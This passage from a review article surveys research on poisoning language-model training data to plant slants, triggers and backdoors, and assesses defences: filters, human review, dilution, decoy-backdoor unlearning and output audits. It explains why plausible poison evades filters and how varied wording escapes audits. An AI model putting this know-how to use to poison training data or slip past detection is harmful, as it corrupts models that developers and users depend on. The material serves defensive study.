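A simple calculation shows the difference. Suppose that 10% of poisoned answers lean towards the target in some way, compared with 2% of clean answers. If a share s of the data is poisoned, the proportion of all answers that lean towards it is

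10%·s + 2%·(1 − s).

At s = 40% this comes to 5.2%, whether the dataset has 5,000 answers or 10,000. A model that imitates its data will learn roughly that proportion. With a trigger phrase, the relevant proportion is the share of poisoned documents among those containing the phrase. All of those are poisoned, however large the rest of the dataset is, so the attacker only needs enough of them for the model to learn the pattern.

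This would also explain why ten poems were enough in *PoisonForge*, whose clean data contained none of that kind. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (Halder, Dey and Pehlevan, 2026) found that models got steadily worse at predicting clean text as a larger share of their pretraining text was corrupted without a trigger. But clean data don't always dilute a bias. In Clarke and colleagues' experiment, adding lists written for other users made the model reply to Michael in German, presumably because it could then learn from the contrast.

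The explanation is plausible but not well tested. The Phantom Transfer result comes from one target and one student model, and nobody has varied both the trigger and the amount of clean data in the same experiment. The gibberish study leaves open whether its backdoors would survive the later training that turns a base model into a chatbot. In one of its smaller tests, more training on clean text slowly weakened a different backdoor.

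### Correct answers in unusual proportions

Suppose a prompt asks for an example of a liquid, and 10% of honest answers mention tea, compared with 15% of answers from a model that favours the UK. Tea is a correct answer, and seeing it once would raise a reviewer's estimate that the dataset is poisoned only from 50% to 60%. But among 1,000 such answers, about 100 would mention tea in an honest dataset and about 150 in a biased one. Chance would rarely move the honest figure by more than 20, so the bias would be clear to anyone who knew to count mentions of tea.

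Jürß and Liò (2026), in *Towards Identifying the Dataset Biases Causing Phantom Transfer*, looked for such a bias without knowing its target. They converted each answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning, subtracted the numbers for a clean model's answer to the same instruction, and averaged the results over the dataset. They then checked which terms were closest to this average. When they had a clean version of the model that wrote the data, a term related to the true target was among the 20 closest for 97% of the datasets, and terms related to a wrong target appeared 7% of the time. When they didn't have that version, the figures were 57% and 11%.

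The average cancels out most of what the answers have in common with honest ones, so a faint difference becomes visible. This method often revealed only the general area of the bias, such as religion instead of Catholicism, and it can't distinguish praise from criticism. Every dataset was fully poisoned with a single bias, which makes the task easier than it would be for a developer with a mixed dataset. Still, Jürß and Liò succeeded where judges that examined one example at a time had failed, which is good evidence that the bias belongs to the dataset as a whole.

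Deleting suspicious answers can itself change the mix of answers in a dataset. *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (2026) considers whether a filter could pass on a bias through which examples it keeps, even if every remaining example passes inspection. The study found only weak signs of this, and some student models acquired the teacher's behaviour even when the filter had removed very little. But the idea matches a result from learning theory, in which an attacker who can only reject honest examples still makes a chosen mistake more likely.

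The bias in Phantom Transfer comes from the attacker's responses, as it did in Yan and colleagues' attack. Paraphrasing the responses wasn't enough to remove the bias, because a paraphrase keeps the attacker's choice of what to say.

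## What do review, filtering and audits catch?

Review, filtering and audits catch poison that is wrong, clumsy or low-quality much more reliably than poison that reads like ordinary data. In one study, the same filter removed 99% of one set of slanted answers and did no better than chance on another. Some changes to training weaken an attack even if nobody finds the poisoned examples, and an audit of the finished model can reveal a planted phrase. These methods also have drawbacks and limits.

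### Has anyone tested human reviewers?

Researchers who study poisoned instruction data often say their examples would pass human inspection, but this is mostly their own judgement. Wan and colleagues say annotators will miss correctly labelled examples, but they didn't test this with any annotators. Yan and colleagues read some slanted answers, but these came from the trained model, not the training set. *PoisonForge* relied on a language model to rate how natural its examples were. None of these studies hid poisoned examples in a dataset and asked people to find them.

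Chen and colleagues' study comes closest to testing whether a reviewer would notice slanted answers. An annotator recognised a slant in most of the partisan answers, but was reading only political answers. Someone who came across a partisan answer among hundreds of recipes and poems would have less reason to look for a slant.

Reading everything is also slow. At half a minute per example, one person would need about 430 hours to read a dataset the size of Alpaca. If this reviewer caught half of 520 poisoned examples and wrongly rejected 5% of the honest ones, 260 poisoned examples would remain and almost 2,600 honest ones would be lost. In the Joe Biden experiments, 260 poisoned examples worked as well as 520, so the review would not have weakened the attack.

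Counting topics might help more than judging answers. A random sample of 300 examples from that dataset would contain about three of the poisoned questions about Biden. Each looks normal on its own, but only seven of Alpaca's 52,000 original instructions mention Biden, so three in a sample of 300 would be very odd. To notice this, the reviewer would have to know what the dataset normally contains.

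### Filters that look for surprising examples

Wan and colleagues tested a filter based on training loss, which tends to be high for wrongly labelled examples. They trained a three-billion-parameter model for two passes over data that included 100 such examples, computed the loss on every example and removed those with the highest loss.

Removing 6.3% of the training data eliminated half the poisoned examples. With roughly 5,000 training examples, that means discarding about 270 clean examples along with 50 poisoned ones. After retraining on the remaining data, the model misclassified 35.2% of the test texts as positive, compared with 92.8% without the filter. Its accuracy on ordinary validation data fell by 3.0%.

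The result depended on when the researchers measured the loss. Before the model had trained on the data, they would have had to remove 22.4% of the examples to get rid of half the poison. After six passes, they would have had to remove 53.2%, which is no better than deleting examples at random, because by then the model had learned the false labels. A developer who doesn't know which examples are poisoned has no easy way to tell when to measure the loss.

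This test used only false labels. True labels usually produce a much lower loss, so the filter should work less well on them. The correctly labelled examples in the same study were often borderline cases, and some may also have had a fairly high loss, but the researchers didn't test the filter on them.

Even false labels don't always produce a high loss. In *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks*, Wu, Hong and colleagues (2026) poisoned data related to three benchmarks with outputs that were wrong for the task. They tried two filters. One used GPT-2, an older language model, to look for inputs with high perplexity. The other looked for outputs with a high loss after two passes of training.

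Both filters flag examples with high perplexity or loss, but the poisoned examples tended to have low values. Poisoned inputs had lower perplexity than clean ones in all three tasks, with a median of 59 against 233 for tweets. At a cutoff that wrongly flagged no more than 5% of clean examples, the perplexity filter caught 2.8% of the poison in one task and none in the other two. The loss filter did even worse. In two tasks, practically every poisoned output had a lower loss than every clean one.

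The poisoned examples in each task shared one target behaviour and made up 2% to 10% of the data, so the models had probably learned it within two passes. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that removing low-loss examples instead might have found the poison. This would have worked very well in this experiment, but it would have missed the false labels in the 2023 study. A developer could remove both extremes, but would lose more honest data, including easy examples whose loss is low because the model already knows the answer.

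### Filters that judge quality

Yan and colleagues had ChatGPT rate every training example and kept only those above a cutoff from earlier work on data quality. About 9,200 of the 52,002 examples (18%) remained. The poisoning rate was 1% before filtering. The table shows the rate after filtering and how much quality the model trained on unfiltered poisoned data had lost on each topic, as rated by GPT-4 on a ten-point scale.

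| Planted slant | Quality lost on the topic | Poison removed | Poisoning rate after filtering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative, OpenAI | 2.6 points | 99% | 0.03% |
| Negative, Joe Biden | 2.0 points | 97% | 0.15% |
| Positive, OpenAI | 1.0 point | 98% | 0.13% |
| Negative, abortion | 1.0 point | 88% | 0.70% |
| Positive, abortion | 0.7 points | 84% | 0.90% |
| Positive, Joe Biden | 0.7 points | 80% | 1.14% |

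The filter worked best on the slants that lowered quality the most. It removed 80% of the praise for Biden but also 82% of everything else, so the poisoning rate rose slightly. ChatGPT apparently rated these examples about as good as honest ones. The link between quality loss and filtering isn't perfect, since two slants each lowered quality by one point and the filter handled them quite differently. The quality figures also describe the trained model's answers, not the training examples that ChatGPT rated.

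The filter also removed nearly all the examples with an irrelevant line of code, leaving a poisoning rate of 0.07%. When the researchers trained new models on the filtered data, the results for the code attack, both slants on OpenAI and the negative slant on Biden were close to those of a clean model. The other three slants became weaker but didn't disappear.

Losing 82% of the data may matter less than it seems, because *LIMA* suggests that a thousand good examples can be enough for instruction tuning. The bigger problem is that around 106 examples praising Biden survived in the remaining 18%. The judge was a 2023 version of ChatGPT, and a current model would probably detect more. But a better judge might still not be enough, since one given both the attack method and the target flagged at most 5.8% of the Phantom Transfer answers.

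### A test with nothing obviously wrong

Furukawa and Oprea (2026), in *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning*, mixed 100 poisoned examples with 5,040 honest ones on mathematics. The planted behaviour was a privacy leak rather than a slant, and the poisoned examples contained no harmful or badly written text. The researchers tested ten detection set-ups. Nine came from applying three anomaly detectors, which learn what typical text looks like and flag exceptions, to the instructions, the responses and both together. In the tenth, a language model judged each instruction-response pair on points such as relevance, safety and privacy.

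Five of the ten set-ups caught nothing. The best overall, a detector that looked only at responses, caught 39% of the poison, and 37% of the examples it flagged were poisoned. Another set-up caught 40%, but only 2% of its flags were correct, which is roughly the share of poison in the whole dataset. The language model caught 4%, and less than 2% of its flags were correct, so choosing examples at random would have worked about as well.

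The best result shows that plausible poison can differ from honest data in ways a detector can measure. But the same detector caught nothing when applied to the instructions, and a developer without a list of poisoned examples couldn't have known which set-up to trust.

### Why plausible poison gets through

A filter scores each example and removes those with the worst scores. This helps only if poisoned and honest examples tend to get different scores. If they don't, a filter that discards a tenth of the data will discard about a tenth of the poison, and the poisoning rate will stay about the same. That is roughly what happened with the loss filter after six passes and with the quality filter on praise for Biden.

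Most of these scores measure damage, such as a wrong label, odd wording or an answer that doesn't address the question. An attacker who chooses among acceptable answers does little damage of this kind, so the filter has little to detect. RONI, a similar defence for spam filters, also missed most of the attack emails that did little general harm.

An attack can have a large effect and still get past a filter. The positive slant on abortion had one of the larger effects in the study, but the filter removed its examples at almost the same rate as clean ones.

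### Adding clean answers or replacing old ones

A developer can weaken a slant on a topic by adding honest examples on the same topic, without knowing which existing ones are poisoned. Yan and colleagues tested this with 260 poisoned examples, or 0.5% of the data. The third column of the table gives a simple prediction, which assumes the slant is proportional to the poisoned share of the topic's examples. With 260 clean and 260 poisoned examples, the prediction is about 22%, half of the 44.5% figure for no clean examples.

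| Clean examples on the topic | Negative answers about Biden | Prediction for Biden | Python answers with the planted line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 10 | 44.5% | 44.5% | 29.3% |
| 130 | 29.0% | 29.7% | 17.1% |
| 260 | 21.5% | 22.3% | 14.0% |
| 390 | 14.5% | 17.8% | 5.5% |
| 520 | 13.0% | 14.8% | 1.2% |

The first row shows the code attack without the 131 Python examples already in Alpaca's data, and the second row shows it on the original dataset. The political slant followed the prediction closely. With twice as many clean examples as poisoned ones, 13% of the answers were still negative, compared with none from the clean Alpaca. The code habit faded much faster, perhaps because the line was irrelevant and therefore harder to learn.

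The drawback is that the defender has to guess which topic the attacker will target. Covering the most popular programming languages is feasible, but Yan and colleagues point out that nobody can cover every controversial subject. A set of 520 examples for each of a thousand topics would be ten times the size of Alpaca. An attacker who could also add more examples would cancel some of the benefit.

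If developers replaced every response, they wouldn't have to guess which ones were poisoned. Yan and colleagues didn't test this, but their control experiment with ordinary responses suggests that it would remove slanted answers. It wouldn't help against poisoned reviews, whose labels are already correct. Replacing the responses would be cheap for a dataset the size of Alpaca, but the model would pick up the habits and biases of whoever or whatever wrote the new ones.

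### Changing how the model trains

Models can take longer to learn poisoned examples than ordinary ones, so stopping training early can limit the attack. When Wan and colleagues stopped after two passes through the training data instead of ten, the success rate of the false-label attack fell from 92.8% to 21.4%, and validation accuracy was 4.5% lower. When they kept all ten passes but cut the learning rate (the size of each training step) to a tenth, the success rate fell to 29.9%, and accuracy was 8.0% lower.

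This drawback affects the developer whether or not there is an attack. Early stopping may also be less effective against plausible responses. Yan and colleagues trained their main models for only three passes, Alpaca's normal schedule, and 26 poisoned examples were enough to make a quarter of the answers about Biden negative.

Developers often calculate the loss only on the response, as in the formula for instruction tuning, but they can also include the instruction. In *PoisonForge*, this lowered the average attack success rate on three models from 38.6% to 17.7%. According to the paper, including the instruction spreads the training signal over more tokens, so the planted words have less influence. This should add little computation, because the model has to process the instruction anyway. But the attack still worked fairly often, and the test covered planted words, not slanted opinions.

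Asking the trained model to be fair did much less. When Yan and colleagues appended a request for accurate, unbiased answers to each user's instruction, the slants in Alpaca barely changed, though the code attack weakened somewhat. The request worked better on GPT-3.5-turbo, a stronger model, whose share of negative answers about Biden fell from 29% to 12%, still far above a clean model's.

### Planting a decoy backdoor and removing it

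*Merging Triggers, Breaking Backdoors* (Kim and Lee, 2026) proposes MB-Defense, in which the developer deliberately adds more poison to the training data. The developer inserts four harmless triggers, each linked to a string of random words and affecting 1% of the examples. The hope is that the model will treat the attacker's trigger and the developer's triggers as the same sort of thing, so that unlearning the known ones also removes the unknown one.

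The unlearning takes place in a second stage, with 128 clean examples. Write x for an instruction and y for its normal answer, x_d for the same instruction with one of the developer's triggers in it, and y_d for the matching random words. Training then reduces

L = CE(x, y) − λ log σ(π(y | x_d) / π(y_d | x_d)).

CE is the ordinary training loss, π is the probability the model gives to an answer, σ is a function that rises smoothly towards 1, and λ is a weight set to 0.1. The first term keeps the model good at normal instructions. The second trains it to raise the probability of the normal answer relative to the random words when a trigger is present.

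Kim and Lee tested the method on attacks that made models rude or made them refuse requests. The triggers were a rare token, a fixed sentence, a sentence structure and a writing style. On Llama2-7B, the attacks succeeded 84–96% of the time without a defence and at most 3.7% with the method. On Qwen3-8B, the rates fell from 36–89% to at most 1.8%. Ordinary training on the same 128 clean examples was far less effective. After it, Llama2-7B still responded rudely to three of the four triggers more than 80% of the time.

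The second stage took less than an hour on four A100 GPUs, after five to eight hours of instruction tuning. A clean Qwen3-8B followed 90.4% of the test instructions correctly, compared with 76.6–88.9% for the defended versions. A clean Llama2-7B followed 57.8% correctly, compared with 48.2–55.0% for its defended versions.

There is some evidence that the triggers merge. Kim and Lee measured how each trigger changed the model's internal state and found that the changes from the attacker's and the developer's triggers overlapped far more than random directions would. But for the rare token and the fixed sentence, the effect of a harmless change to the text overlapped with that of the attacker's trigger about as much, so the model may have been reacting partly to unusual text in general.

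The number of decoys also mattered. On a smaller Qwen model with the rude behaviour, every attack's success rate stayed at or below 0.5% with four decoys, but ranged from 38.5% to 97.2% with six. A developer who knows nothing about an attack can't tune the number of decoys against it.

The tests differ greatly from plausible poisoning. The attacker controlled 20% of the training data, and the planted answers were rude enough for any reader to notice. In a further test, the defence did stop an attack whose trigger was an ordinary phrase, but the planted responses were still rude answers and refusals. A mildly critical answer about a politician is much closer to normal text than to a string of random words, so the model might not connect the critical answer with the random string. The second stage could also have trouble with a trigger like "any question about Biden", because an answer has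 to depend on the question's topic but need not depend on a stray token.

### Recording who supplied each example

Provenance records show where each training example came from. They don't reveal poison by themselves, but a developer can use them to compare contributors and remove everything from a suspicious one. For instance, the developer might find that one contractor wrote every summary that recommends the same unknown shop. The developer can also use the records to limit how much any one person contributes, as Bursztein recommends for spam filters.

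The case for provenance records rests mostly on argument rather than tests. Wan and colleagues mention provenance only as a direction for future work. The records would help less against an attacker who used many accounts, and hardly at all when a developer downloads a whole dataset from a single publisher.

### Auditing the finished model

An audit looks for the planted behaviour in the model's output, so the auditor doesn't need the training data. *Localize-and-Detect* describes an audit for models that insert a word, a sentence or members of a category into their answers to one kind of task. The auditor needs query access to the tuned model and its base model, and a list of tasks that might be affected. The main tests used 141 tasks.

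The first stage looks for tasks on which tuning changed the model most. The auditor gives both models the same text and compares the probabilities they assign to the next token. If these are p for one model and q for the other, and m is their average, the difference is

D = ½ KL(p ‖ m) + ½ KL(q ‖ m), where KL(p ‖ m) = Σ p log(p / m).

D is zero when the two models give every token the same probability. If there were only two possible tokens, and one model gave them 90% and 10% while the other gave them 50% each, D would be about 0.10. The auditor averages D over many positions and prompts, then shortlists the three tasks with the highest scores. Using only the probabilities of the five most likely tokens at each position, which many companies' interfaces provide, worked about as well as using all the probabilities.

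Tuning on clean data also changes a model, so a high score doesn't prove poisoning. In the second stage, the auditor collects 90 answers per shortlisted task from each model and searches for words or short phrases that recur in the tuned model's answers but never appear in the base model's. The auditor reports poisoning if any such word or phrase appears in at least 60% of the tuned model's answers. In one poisoned model, "Guatemala" appeared in 87% of the poems.

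The audit identified the right task for 56 of 108 poisoned Llama models and 61 of 108 poisoned Qwen models. Many of the others had hardly learned the planted behaviour. The audit caught 45 of the 53 Llama models that showed the behaviour at least 60% of the time. Strong attacks and detection overlap partly because the study used 60% as both its definition of success and the audit's threshold. The audit wrongly flagged one of 30 clean models, in which the phrase "make sure" kept recurring in dialogue summaries. An earlier kind of audit, which tries to recover a hidden trigger phrase, flagged none of the 18 poisoned models the researchers tried it on, because these attacks have no such phrase.

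Generating 90 answers from the tuned model took about 2.3 minutes per task on an H100 GPU, so a shortlist of three tasks needs about seven minutes, plus time for the base model. Doubling the length of the answers doubled the GPU time and let the second stage recognise 69 of the Llama models instead of 64 when the auditor already knew the right task. Running the second stage on all 141 tasks took about 31 times as long as using the shortlist and gave much worse results. It wrongly flagged 21 of the 30 clean models and named the right task for only 16 of the 108 poisoned Llama models. This happened because searching more tasks turns up more recurring phrases that are unrelated to poisoning.

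The audit has several blind spots:

- If the poisoned task isn't on the auditor's list, the audit usually misses the attack. When the researchers removed that task from the list, they got a clean verdict for 100 of the 108 Llama models.
- It can miss content that the base model already produces. It had trouble with "Birds" in poems for this reason.
- Broad honest training data can push the poisoned task off the shortlist. When the honest data covered 40 or 100 tasks instead of 20, the audit named the right task for at most two of 12 models, compared with eight before. A shortlist of ten tasks brought this back to eight, at 3.3 times the cost of the second stage.
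- An attacker can vary the planted wording. Most attempts to do this weakened the attack, but one that used five different names for the same thing stayed above 60% and escaped.

A political slant is even harder to detect, because a model can criticise the same person in different words every time. The second stage then has no recurring phrase to find, and the researchers tried only the first stage on virtual prompt injection. In one set of tests, the first stage ranked the affected kind of request first among 47 groups for all four pairs of models. In another, with 14 groups, it did so for six of seven poisoned pairs and none of eight clean ones. An auditor could use this ranking to choose which answers to read, but someone would still have to decide whether those answers were slanted.
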